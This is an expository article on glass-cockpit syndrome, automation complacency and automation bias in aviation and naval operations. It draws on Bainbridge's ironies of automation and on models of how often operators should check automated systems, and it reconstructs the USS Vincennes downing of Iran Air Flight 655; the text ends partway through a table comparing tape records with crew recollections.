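# Glass-cockpit syndrome and automation complacency

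## What the term means and where it came from

Glass-cockpit syndrome is a name for the errors of judgment that crews make when computer screens flood them with information, stress is high and they communicate poorly with one another. A glass cockpit is a control station whose instruments are computer-driven screens instead of separate dials. The phrase comes from airliners, but the syndrome came to public notice through a disaster at sea. On July 3, 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard, because its crew had taken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter. On October 6 the Armed Services Committee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on the psychology of the mistake. (An official index, GovInfo's *Committee on Armed Services (House)*, has an entry for testimony that day on the "downing of the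 Iranian airliner".)

According to Rochlin's *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes* (1990), five psychologists testified before the committee, all of whom had come to it through the American Psychological Association. Squires's newspaper report that December, *Peril for Pilots*, defined the syndrome by three conditions that together lead a crew into serious misjudgments and sometimes accidents: too much technical data, poor communication within the crew, and stress from outside.

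The witnesses told the committee that complicated devices often isolate the people who most need to talk to each other. Richard Pew, who managed the experimental psychology department at the research firm BBN Systems and Technologies, added that people make more mistakes when they have to switch to another task before finishing the first, because they must keep the first one in memory. Robert Helmreich, of the University of Texas, thought that most military personnel believed themselves "impervious to stress", and that a team that knew it was vulnerable would cope better.

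On this account, glass-cockpit syndrome covers two effects that high-tech equipment can have on crews, which Squires calls "seemingly contradictory". Some crews relax and take a less active part in control. In Pew's words, they "regard the computer's recommendation as more authoritative than is warranted". Helmreich called this "automation complacency". Other crews face so much data from so many systems that they ignore much of it.

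Helmreich's own example does not fit the second effect well. He said that cockpit recorders in two recent airline crashes had recorded the crews talking about "how the systems sure were screwed up". The systems were working, but the crews never checked, and they crashed. A pilot who complains that an instrument is broken has presumably noticed what it shows. Those crews disbelieved correct data, which is different from having too much of it to read. Squires does not report how much data was on their screens.

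The testimony was expert opinion, so the syndrome began as an interpretation of a few accidents, and Squires's account includes no figures for how often either effect occurs. Rochlin notes that the panel also wanted more government support for research on decisions under stress, and complained that the Office of Naval Research and other federal agencies were giving too little. That is no reason to dismiss what the psychologists said.

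### Two ways to miss a failing engine

A hypothetical flight shows how much the two effects differ. A computer monitors both engines of an airliner. When a reading goes out of range, the computer displays a message on a central screen and recommends an action. The pilots can also press a button to see the raw readings, such as oil pressure and vibration. Over the ocean at night, the oil pressure in the left engine starts to fall.

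Suppose first that the flight is quiet and the computer's alerting function has failed, so no message appears. The pilots could see the falling pressure by pressing the button once. But in all their years of flying, a message has come up whenever an engine was in trouble, so neither of them presses the button.

Now suppose the computer is working perfectly, but lightning has just knocked out part of the electrical system. The oil-pressure message appears ninth in a list of fourteen. A chime is sounding, a controller wants a reply, and the pilots never read that far.

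In both cases the crew misses a failing engine. On the quiet night they relied too much on the computer, while after the lightning strike the computer was right but they made no use of it. The remedies also differ, and they partly conflict. The quiet crew needs a habit of checking the raw readings, and probably some practice with a computer that fails. The same habit would give the busy crew even more to read. A shorter list with the most urgent message at the top would help them, as would a clear agreement about who flies and who reads. But if the most urgent message is nearly always at the top, pilots may well stop checking the raw readings.

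Researchers now have separate names for most of the problems that glass-cockpit syndrome covers. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less often than its chance of error and the stakes warrant. It concerns the rate of checking, so a crew can be complacent even on a flight where nothing fails. A crew that checks every ten minutes and misses a failure that begins and ends between two checks may have been checking often enough. The term is therefore hard to apply after an accident, when everyone knows which reading the crew should have looked at.

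*Automation bias* means relying on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A crew makes an *omission error* when it misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. It makes a *commission error* when it follows a wrong automated recommendation even though contrary evidence is available. For example, suppose the computer confuses the two engines and recommends shutting down the right-hand one. The crew does so, although the raw readings, one button away, show that the left-hand engine is the faulty one.

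Complacency and automation bias overlap a good deal, and the quiet crew arguably shows both. Complacency concerns how pilots spread their attention over time, while automation bias concerns how they make decisions. A pilot can show automation bias without complacency, for example by studying the raw readings every ten minutes but still deferring to the computer when the two disagree.

*Information overload*, which affected the busy crew, occurs when a person receives more information than they can process in the time available, so some of it goes unused. The crew's lapse was not an omission error in the sense above, since the automation did flag the problem. But because they "omitted" to read the message in the ordinary sense of the word, it is easy to mistakenly blame over-reliance for a lapse caused by overload.

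Finally, *verification* means comparing an automated output or a colleague's report with an independent source before acting. Pressing the button verifies the computer's message only if the readings come straight from the sensors. If they pass through the same faulty software, the pilots are consulting one source twice. The definition includes colleagues because a crew can make mistakes that don't involve automation. If the first officer calls out "right engine" and the captain reaches for the right-hand lever without checking, the captain has failed to verify, but it would be odd to call that automation bias. Richard Nisbett, a University of Michigan psychologist, told the committee that under stress "people may treat other people's judgments as fact". This applies directly to the Vincennes, whose computer held correct data that the crew did not check.

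Glass-cockpit syndrome is a label for an occasion on which certain circumstances and certain errors came together. Despite the word "syndrome", it is not a medical condition, as it has no diagnostic criteria and nobody carries it from one flight to the next. The label does not establish which circumstances, if any, produced which errors. Squires calls it a situation that leads crews into error, whereas Rochlin calls it a property of large, highly sophisticated technical systems that operate under high stress, with high stakes and in full public view. On Rochlin's reading, investigators who look only at the crew are looking in the wrong place.

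### What the screens replaced

Older cockpits with dials could also overwhelm a pilot. In *Safety at a Glance*, Young (2025) describes them from long experience as an airline captain and flight engineer. Six round gauges showed basic flight information, including airspeed, altitude and heading. The engine and system gauges could be anywhere, including behind the copilot's knee, and a pilot could miss a warning light overhead. By the mid-1970s the average transport aircraft had more than a hundred cockpit instruments and controls.

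People recognized the danger of giving pilots too many things to look at decades before the 1988 label. In the early 1940s David Morrison, later a founder of the Flight Safety Foundation, worked with a US Navy program on cockpit safety. He concluded that many accidents that investigators had blamed on pilot error were caused by scattered displays and a lack of standards for instrument panels. In 1945 he patented a prototype that combined the instruments in a single readout. Manufacturers could start building something like it in the 1970s using cathode ray tubes, and they later switched to liquid crystal screens. The glass cockpit was therefore partly a solution to the problem that the 1988 label associates with it.

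Young lists several benefits of glass cockpits that NASA and others found. Pilots could read exact numbers without the error that comes from viewing a needle at an angle. More data fitted into less space, which made scanning quicker, and one screen could overlay weather or terrain on the route. In 1984 Airbus began taking orders for the A320, the first airliner with a full glass cockpit and digital fly-by-wire controls (a computer carries the pilot's commands to the control surfaces). In what became a fairly standard layout, each pilot has one screen for flight data and one for navigation and aircraft systems, and a central screen between them shows engine data and warnings in plain text. Airlines also saved money. Because computers monitored the engines, they no longer needed a flight engineer, and crews shrank from three people to two. Flight Safety Foundation (1991) called the latest transport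 aircraft "a triumph of advanced technology", citing their economics as well as their displays.

It is less clear whether the screens reduced the crew's workload. Researchers at Britannia Airways measured pilots' workload by heart rate over 73 flight sectors. Young reports that the results strongly supported what the company's pilots had been saying, that the newer Boeing 767 was almost always noticeably less work than the older 737-200. The data also suggested that automation can reduce the flying pilot's workload while increasing the other pilot's. When NASA interviewed Boeing 757 pilots, about half said that automation had not reduced their workload. Heart rate is an indirect measure and interviews are subjective, so neither result is conclusive.

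Better displays did not clearly improve crew performance either. In *The impact of cockpit automation on crew coordination and communication*, volunteer airline pilots flew a simulated mission in either the traditional DC-9-30 or its glass-cockpit derivative, the MD-88. The differences between the crews were generally small, and any that appeared favored the older aircraft. The result comes from one simulated mission and is only weak evidence about how crews handle rare emergencies.

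One possible reason is that a pilot can be shown something without grasping it. Flight Safety Foundation (1989) said that screen formats and color coding improve the transfer of information, but that information can pass from machine to human "without understanding". Young quotes another worry from the same year, that automation had turned the pilot into a systems manager who watches displays for deviations, "a classic vigilance task", which people do badly, especially when tired. Britannia's researchers came to a similar view from their simulator tests of abnormal operations. The tests favored the glass cockpit, but the main problem the researchers saw was boredom and under-arousal, which is close to the opposite of a flood of information.

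### An old word and a short-lived label

Accident analysts were writing about complacency well before the hearing. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has collected confidential incident reports from pilots and controllers since 1976, defined it as "self-satisfaction that may result in non-vigilance", based on an unjustified assumption that the system is in a satisfactory state. An analyst reading an incident report cannot observe self-satisfaction, which is a state of mind, and is likely to infer it from the fact that somebody missed something. Using complacency to explain the miss is then circular. Defining complacency by how often operators check avoids this problem, at least where someone can record how often they look.

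The 1988 label seems to have fallen out of use quickly. Rochlin used it two years later, crediting it to one of the psychologists without giving a name, and complained that neither the committee nor the Navy nor the Defense Department had shown any interest in following up the idea. Researchers continued to study the problems it covered under other names. They kept the term "complacency", added "automation bias" in the 1990s, and have largely studied overload separately. "Glass cockpit" is still the everyday term for the hardware.

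### The causal claim

The label does, however, suggest that information overload causes operators to over-rely on their displays, which is a stronger claim than anything Squires quotes from the witnesses. The obvious mechanism is that verification takes time, so a crew short of time will drop it early and use the computer's summary, the quickest answer available. If this is right, the pilots on the invented flight would be more likely to obey a mistaken "shut down right engine" instruction just after the lightning strike than on the quiet night. An experimenter could test this by keeping the computer's reliability the same, raising the amount of information the pilots must handle each minute, and counting how often they check the computer and how often they follow its wrong advice.

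The claim could be wrong in at least two ways. Overload might reduce reliance by making crews use their displays less, as the busy crew did with the ninth message. Or over-reliance might have little to do with overload and develop mainly on quiet flights, through long experience with a machine that is nearly always right. Squires's statement that the equipment can "lull" crews into a false sense of security better fits the second possibility, since too much data is unlikely to lull anyone.

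## Theories of why operators stop checking

A crew may stop checking its computer because it is too busy, or because years of uneventful flights have led it to expect checks to find nothing. Both explanations depend on the kind of work automation leaves to people, which engineers call *supervisory control*. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, define it as a process in which a person intermittently gives commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer controls the machinery. Sheridan also divided the supervisor's job into five roles: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. Olson (2000) applied these roles to airliners in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*.

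When a controller clears a flight to a new altitude, the pilots plan how to comply by choosing an autopilot mode, and "teach" the computer by typing in the altitude. They monitor the screens to see whether the aircraft does what they expected, intervene if it doesn't, and learn from the result for next time. The monitoring can last a long time, because a navigation error that a pilot types in before taxiing may have no effect until many hours into the flight.

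Olson writes that as automation took over direct control, pilots made fewer wrong control inputs but more often failed to act when they needed to. This doesn't show that they became less careful, because pilots who seldom touch the controls have fewer chances to move them the wrong way and more occasions when the only possible mistake is to do nothing.

### The ironies of automation

The classic account of why people monitor automation badly comes from Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process industries, with some examples from flight decks. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. She argues that the designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The operator is also left with the tasks the designer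 doesn't know how to automate, which are mostly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Operators lose the skills needed to take over when they don't use them. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing back and forth around the target. After a long period of monitoring, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Such an operator can't easily tell whether an odd reading means that the system is faulty or that their last correction was clumsy. Since something has usually gone wrong by the time a takeover is necessary, Bainbridge argued that the operator then needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

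Knowledge fades in a similar way. The operator also needs a current picture of what the process is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes early to build that picture. An operator who must quickly take over from a computer has to act on very little information.

Bainbridge thought monitoring was harder than it looks. She cited laboratory studies of vigilance, in which people watch for rare signals, as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems. But somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators will not watch it closely if it has worked acceptably for years. Managers can require operators to record readings at intervals, but people can do this without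 noticing what the numbers are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

Bainbridge also argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task". Designers install the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot follow its reasoning in real time and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If they installed it because human judgment was not good enough, it is also unclear why the operator's judgment should prevail when the two disagree.

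Two remarks in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" apply directly to glass cockpits, although few airliners had them when it was published in 1983. She warned that operators with long practice on computer-generated displays may be in serious trouble if an emergency takes those displays away, so she favored a suggestion to wire the main readings directly to their instruments. She also speculated that people might learn less about a process from a display they can absorb without thinking, because research showed that people remember material better when they have had to process its meaning.

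Bainbridge ran no experiment, and the half-hour limit comes from tasks much duller than flying an airliner with a colleague to talk to. The general point has held up better than the number. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, still argue that perfect vigilance is "fundamentally impossible", though their paper is also a theoretical commentary. Knowing that nobody can watch perfectly is not enough for a designer to estimate how much watching to expect.

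Bainbridge also thought that operators do not always come to trust the machine. She knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless management was present. She explained this by saying that monitoring without the chance to use one's skills is among the worst kinds of job, "very boring but very responsible". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

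### What a check is worth

Bainbridge's argument explains why checking is hard to keep up, but some checks are not worth making in the first place. A check takes time that the operator could spend on something else, so it pays only if

(probability of an undetected error) × (loss avoided by catching it) > cost of the check.

Suppose a check takes an operator one minute, and missing an error is as bad as losing 500 minutes. If the computer is wrong in 1 case out of 1,000, a check saves half a minute on average, which is less than the minute it takes. If the computer is wrong in 1 case out of 100, a check saves five minutes on average and is worth making. The break-even point is an error rate of 1 in 500.

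In the invented flight struck by lightning, a minute spent checking one reading is a minute taken from thirteen other messages and a controller waiting for an answer. Suppose that, with this delay counted, each check is equivalent to losing eight minutes. With an error rate of 1 in 100, a check still saves only five minutes on average, so the pilots should skip it. They trust the computer no more than before and still believe it is wrong once in a hundred cases. They check less because overload has increased what they give up to make each check.

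Some evidence suggests that the time and effort of checking matter in practice. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study by Arye Ephrath in which a computer aid made performance worse, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In extreme cases, operators may have no time to check at all. The Patriot air-defense missile has an automatic mode that gives its operators about fifteen seconds to veto an engagement, which Cummings and colleagues consider too short to sort out false targets or to tell friend from foe by other means. Even an operator who deeply distrusts the computer could fail to verify its decision in that time.

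Overload doesn't justify every skipped check, however. If a miss loses 50,000 minutes instead of 500, a check at an error rate of 1 in 100 saves 500 minutes on average, and few competing tasks are worth that much. The emergency may also make the computer less reliable. If the lightning has raised its error rate to 1 in 20, checking for a 500-minute error saves 25 minutes on average, which is worthwhile even if it means losing eight minutes elsewhere.

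The formula includes only errors that nobody else will catch, so a pilot who expects a colleague to catch errors has less reason to check. Suppose each pilot believes that the other catches nine errors out of ten. If an error occurs in 1 case in 100, each pilot expects the other to miss one in only 1 case in 1,000, and a one-minute check no longer seems worthwhile. If both pilots reason this way, neither checks, so both are wrong about how many errors the other catches.

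Operators also have to estimate the error rate, which is hard when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that a computer is wrong less than once in 500 cases, a person would have to see it get about 1,500 cases right in a row. They would also have to check all 1,500, since an unchecked error can pass as a correct output. A crew that stops checking early therefore gets little evidence that it should start again.

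### Missing a failure without being complacent

A pilot who watches an engine for hours has to decide how often to look, as well as whether a given look is worthwhile. Suppose that failures arise at random, once every 1,000 minutes on average, that a look still uses one minute of the pilot's time, and that each minute of unnoticed failure is as bad as losing five minutes of that time. Looking every *T* minutes uses 1/*T* minutes per minute of flight. A failure goes unnoticed for half an interval on average, which adds a loss of (1/1,000) × 5 × *T*/2, or *T*/400. The total loss, 1/*T* + *T*/400, is lowest when *T* is 20 minutes. If competing tasks make the time spent on each look four times as valuable, the best interval doubles to 40 minutes.

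With the original costs, looking exactly every 20 minutes is the best a pilot can do on this schedule. Even then, one failure in four will go unnoticed for more than 15 minutes because it starts within five minutes of a look. An investigator who knows only that the crew missed the failure for 15 minutes cannot tell whether the pilot was checking every 20 minutes or had stopped looking altogether.

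Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure does not by itself prove an operator was complacent. By their definition, an operator is complacent only if they sampled the instrument less often than the optimal rate. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they objected that the word blames the operator for behavior that "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". On the figures above, a reading hidden behind several menus takes more effort to check, so pilots who check it less often are responding sensibly to a bad display.

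The standard is also demanding for researchers, who have to work out the optimal rate before they can call anyone complacent. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted this for a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated. Its model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In data from earlier experiments, people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored it in a way that carried a higher penalty, as complacency would predict, but their monitoring became more efficient over time. The paper describes this improvement as inconsistent with complacency, presumably because growing trust should have made their monitoring worse.

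That inference is reasonable but not conclusive. People can improve at a new task overall while still checking one part of it too little, and they can move toward the optimum without reaching it. The model also implied that the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict the formula for a single check. The two can agree if every error rate considered is well above the break-even point. If checks are worthwhile at both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the difference between those rates does not change the decision. Failures are much rarer in an airliner, so differences in reliability could change whether a check is worthwhile there.

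### Where attention goes

The cost-benefit account treats checking as a decision, but people do not consciously decide whether to make each check. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey put more weight on attention in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects both experts and novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias also affects experts, novices and teams, and they concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

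Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model connects automation complacency and automation bias. Experience with a reliable system, together with attitudes to technology, makes operators inclined to rely on the automation. Whether they act on that tendency depends on the situation, especially their workload. If they do, they pay less attention to the raw data, either looking at it less often or looking without taking it in. Either can lead to an omission error or a commission error. If nothing bad follows, operators come to see skipping checks as harmless, and the tendency grows. Noticing a failure weakens it.

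The cost-benefit account leaves out operators who look at information without taking it in. Suppose the computer wrongly recommends shutting down the right engine. The captain calls up the raw readings, glances at the low oil pressure on the left, and shuts down the right engine anyway. The captain has made the effort to check but gained nothing from it. Counting how often the captain looked at the readings would show no complacency, although the verification clearly failed.

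This account fits the claim that overload encourages over-reliance better than Bainbridge's does, since competing tasks are central to it. It is also harder to refute, because a model in which the person, the situation and the machine all interact can fit many results unless its users say beforehand which factor will matter and how much. Later trials can test the bolder conclusion about training.

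The ergonomics researchers Young and Stanton, in *Attention and automation*, proposed nearly the opposite mechanism. In their "malleable attentional resources theory", a person's capacity for attention shrinks when the workload falls. Most accounts of overload instead assume a fixed capacity that demands may exceed. On Young and Stanton's theory, the crew on the quiet night has less attention available than it would on a moderately busy one, and a sudden emergency would come when that capacity is lowest. They developed the theory from a review of earlier research to explain the finding that too little mental work harms performance.

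A common way to reconcile the two mechanisms is a curve on which performance peaks at moderate workload. Cummings and colleagues use one adapted from a 1908 law about arousal. The peak is hard to locate in advance because, as they say, the point of overload depends on the task, the level of automation, the pace of operations, training, experience and other factors. Without an independent estimate of that point, anyone can explain a missed warning afterward by claiming that the crew had too little work or too much.

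### Is complacency a folk model?

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, used complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday notion that researchers have adopted as if it were a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts. They also argued that folk models are hard to falsify and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

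Citing complacency in incident reports can lead to circular reasoning. Nobody calls a crew complacent if it catches the problem, however rarely it checked, so no observation can count against the explanation. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance.

In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended three concepts that they believed Dekker, Hollnagel and another critic, David Woods, had attacked: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on around them), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that a large body of experiments supported each concept, and that researchers could measure them through behavior, bodily responses and people's own ratings. They also argued that the concepts were distinct from performance. If so, a researcher can measure low trust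 or high workload separately from an error and test whether it predicts the error, so explaining the error this way need not be circular.

The critics are right about much of the everyday use of "complacency", including NASA's old definition, self-satisfaction. The reply shows that related concepts can do better, but complacency is not one of the three it defends, and being able to measure trust does not show that trust causes low checking. In the lightning example, checking fell although trust did not change.

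Moray and Inagaki's standard answers the first two charges more directly. It breaks complacency down into the rate at which a crew looks and the optimal rate, so a crew that misses a failure may still not be complacent. *A Sampling Model* used monitoring data to argue against complacency, which shows that the idea can be tested. The standard also concerns performance instead of a state of mind, as Dekker and Hollnagel had asked.

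Their third objection is harder to answer. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the automation's error rate and can record how often people check it. After a crash, investigators may know neither, and they have to guess how much time and attention each check would have taken. If they then call the crew complacent, they are relying on the credibility of experiments whose conditions nobody can reproduce.

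The dispute later broadened to whose thinking researchers should study. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, contrasted two models, one in which a person's cognition is judged against a norm and one in which people and equipment make sense of events together. *Broken components versus broken systems*, a response to one of his papers on situation awareness, agreed that treating a person as a broken component is wrong, but kept the concept of situation awareness and applied it to the whole system. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) used Bainbridge's word "irony" for a solution that makes a problem larger, and extended it to their own field's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation.

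On the system view, how often one person checks the instruments may be the wrong measure. A captain who never looks at the oil pressure is not a danger if the first officer looks and speaks up. Two pilots who each check the instruments sensibly can still fail if neither tells the other what they saw.

### What each theory predicts

Most of these accounts predict that crews will monitor little or poorly on a long, quiet flight with a reliable computer, though for different reasons. They differ more over what would improve monitoring. Young and Stanton's theory implies that giving an underoccupied crew some extra work should help, because attentional capacity should grow with demand. The cost-benefit account implies that extra work can only make checks harder to justify. Bainbridge's argument suggests that a short period of manual control in each shift would make operators better at taking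 over but would do less for their monitoring, which she thought needed alarms.

Both the cost-benefit account and the attentional account predict that operators will check less when their workload rises. If the cost-benefit account is right, making checks quicker or penalties for errors larger should restore checking, and operators' stated trust should not have changed. If the attentional account is right, these remedies may only partly work, and some operators should look straight at the correct reading and still follow the wrong advice. An eye tracker could distinguish the two accounts by showing whether operators who missed a fault had looked at it.

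Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism could be tested by checking whether a rating of an operator's complacency improves predictions of that operator's behavior. If they are right, it should add little once researchers know the display, the workload and the machine's reliability. They offer no alternative prediction of how often operators will look.

None of this yet establishes that a busy operator will obey the computer. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. Wallace Sinaiko that people were willing to let the computer do most of the task assignment when loads were light, but "much more often stepped in" and overrode it when loads were heavy. The causal claim about overload predicts the opposite. The observation is still compatible with less checking, because a person with no time to verify the computer's output can reject it unverified as easily as accept it. An experiment on overload therefore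 also has to count how often people override the computer when it is right.

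## The USS Vincennes: what the displays showed and what the crew reported

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes were very busy when several of them reported a fighter descending toward the ship. The aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655. The ship's radar tracked it from the runway until two missiles hit it, and correctly recorded a steady climb throughout. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's data tapes with what the crew remembered.

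The cruiser was built around Aegis, a combat system that links a long-range radar to computers that can track many ships and aircraft at once. The ship had been in the region for about six weeks and had never fought. Commanders had told their ships to expect Iranian attacks around the July 4 weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. The crew was also thinking of the USS Stark, an American warship that Iraq's air force had attacked by mistake in May 1987.

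At 6:15 Greenwich time, mid-morning in the Gulf, the Vincennes's helicopter reported that Iranian gunboats had fired on it. The Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery went after the boats and opened fire at 6:43. The airliner took off four minutes later. The Vincennes was still firing at boats eight minutes after its missiles hit the airliner.

### What the crew could see

The crew ran both fights from the combat information center, a dark room full of consoles. Captain William Rogers and his senior officers faced four flat screens, each 42 inches square. The screens showed a map with a symbol for every ship and aircraft, a line for its direction and speed, and a short label that an operator could type. The screens could not show altitude in real time.

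To find an aircraft's altitude, an operator had to select the aircraft at a console, which the crew called "hooking" it. A text readout then listed the aircraft's track number, identification, course, speed, altitude, transponder codes, bearing and range. The air-warfare officer, who sat to the captain's left, had one of these readouts. Rogers had one too, but he normally did not use it and relied on operators who, he said, were better trained to read it.

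The radar could not show how big an aircraft was, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike. The crew had to identify aircraft by other clues, especially the codes their transponders sent in reply to the ship's radio queries. All aircraft can reply in Mode III, while Mode II is military. The crew had intelligence that Iranian F-14s were using code 1100 in Mode II.

The ship had two ways of reading these codes. Once a minute, its main system queried the aircraft it was tracking and automatically matched each reply to a track. The identification supervisor also had a separate interrogator, the remote control indicator, which displayed replies from within a chosen band of distance called the range gate. When he hooked an aircraft, the gate moved to its position at that moment but did not follow it afterward, so he had to move the gate by hand.

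### From 47 miles to 8

At 6:47, the radar picked up the airliner over the runway at Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away and 900 feet up. It was bound for Dubai and had left 27 minutes late. Standing orders required crews to label every aircraft coming out of Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", so the airliner was under suspicion before anyone had looked at it closely. Some of the operators were also watching an Iranian P-3 patrol plane 62 miles to the west.

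At 6:48, the airliner was 44 miles away at 2,500 feet. The Vincennes radioed a challenge to the P-3, whose crew replied that they were on a search mission and would keep clear.

At 6:49, the ship's rear gun opened fire on another group of boats. An operator broadcast the first warning to the airliner on the military distress frequency, giving the plane's altitude as 4,000 feet and its distance as 40 miles.

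At 6:50, a round jammed in the forward gun. The officer running the surface battle turned the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the rear gun pointing at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks and consoles. In the same minute, the identification supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator typed "F-14" as the aircraft's label on the large screens. The airliner was then about 34 miles away, climbing through 6,160 feet.

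Rear Admiral Anthony Less commanded the task force from a ship in Bahrain. At 6:51, when the aircraft was 28 miles away, the air-warfare officer told him that the Vincennes would fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. Less agreed but told the crew to warn the aircraft first. He had no working data link, so he could not check what the aircraft was.

At 6:52, the airliner came within 20 miles of the ship, flying at about 10,000 feet. The air-warfare officer asked to fire, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected none of the radar signals that a fighter might give off. He let his crew point a fire-control radar at the aircraft. This would alarm a fighter pilot whose plane had a warning receiver, but airliners do not normally carry one.

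At 6:53, the airliner was 16 miles away at 11,230 feet, flying at 371 knots. An inexperienced officer at the air-defense console pressed the button to engage before completing the earlier steps, and a message prompted him to select a weapon. He tried again and got the same message.

At 6:54:05, Rogers turned the firing key, with the airliner a little under 12 miles away. Two missiles left the ship 17 seconds later and reached the airliner 21 seconds after that, 8 miles from the ship and at 13,500 feet. All 290 people aboard the airliner died.

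The radar had tracked the flight for seven minutes and eight seconds. Rogers had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. He spent most of that time attending to the boats, which Fogarty called the "wolf closest to the sled".

Nobody aboard the airliner answered the warnings, and this silence was a major reason the Vincennes crew judged it hostile. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, because he was busy with the climb and had to talk to two sets of controllers. The warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for, and some addressed an "Iranian F-14". The ship could not easily try an air traffic control frequency, because American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civilian band and retuning it could take an hour.

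### A signal from the runway

The tape analysts found that the identification supervisor hooked the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it hooked for almost 90 seconds. On his console, the airliner's symbol moved out over the water toward the ship while the range gate stayed near the airfield. By the end, they were about six or seven miles apart. The supervisor reported Mode II, code 1100. If a military aircraft on the ground replied to his query during those 90 seconds, its code would have appeared on his interrogator, and he would naturally have taken it for the airliner's.

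A signal from the ground 47 miles away would not normally reach a ship. But that morning, layers of air close to the sea trapped radio waves and carried them unusually far, an effect called ducting.

There is good evidence that the Mode II code did not come from the airliner. The ship's main system recorded only one code from it, Mode III 6760, which the control tower had assigned. Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with a Mode II transponder. The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed information about air contacts, queried the airliner again after hearing the supervisor's report and got only a Mode III reply.

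The source of the code is less certain. Fogarty thought that an F-14, an F-4 or a C-130 transport on the ground could have sent it. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, found this plausible but wrote that investigators could not verify the source. The timing also doesn't match exactly. The ninety seconds after takeoff ended at about 6:49, but the supervisor announced the F-14 during the minute beginning at 6:50. He may have taken a while to report what he saw, and Fogarty's team had to estimate some of the times.

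This was an unusual automation error, if it was one at all. The interrogator probably displayed a real signal correctly, but the supervisor, not the software, took it to mean that the aircraft was an F-14, a mistake the equipment made easy. The main system matched codes to aircraft automatically and made the correct match.

Several of the crew also remembered hearing a report of F-14s on the internal voice circuits, which they believed came from the ship's signals-intelligence room. The people in that room denied making the report. Fogarty thought they probably had made it, but said the effect was the same either way because the crew believed it. The F-14 identification would have seemed confirmed to anyone who had heard both reports.

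### Two chances to correct the label

The crew tried to verify the aircraft's identity. On June 28 the task force had sent its ships an airline schedule that listed Flight 655 as leaving Bandar Abbas at 9:50 local time on Tuesdays and Sundays. The identification supervisor checked the schedule when the track first appeared on Sunday, July 3, but did not find the flight. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, blames this partly on the darkness of the room, a difference in time zones and the flight's late departure.

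The crew did try to verify the aircraft's identity by checking the flight schedule, but the check misled them because the airliner was running 27 minutes late and did not match its entry. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, later listed the late departure among the things that made the aircraft look suspicious.

The second chance came at 6:51. One officer had been watching the aircraft's altitude rise slowly through 8,000 to 9,000 feet. He jumped up and told the captain and the air-warfare officer "possible COMAIR", meaning commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. According to Crowe, nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 label. The officer's doubt came from the altitude, which the screens the senior officers were watching did not show. The slow climb did not prove that the aircraft was commercial, since a fighter can climb slowly too.

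Those screens also made the airliner's route look stranger than it was. Civilian flights from Bandar Abbas used an air corridor 20 miles wide, and Flight 655 was well inside it, 3.35 miles west of the center. The air-warfare officer's screen did not show the corridor's width, only a single line drawn slightly west of the true center. Rogers had noticed that airliners usually kept very close to the center line, so he treated Flight 655's distance from it as a reason for suspicion.

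### Recorded and recalled

Fogarty's team interviewed the crew and compared their memories with the tapes. The differences were so large that Fogarty sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist.

| Moment | Ship's tapes | Crew member's memory |
|---|---|---|
| 25 miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet (military-radio operator) |
| 22 miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet (combat systems coordinator) |
| 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet (tactical information coordinator) |
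| 15 miles | about 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (air controller) |
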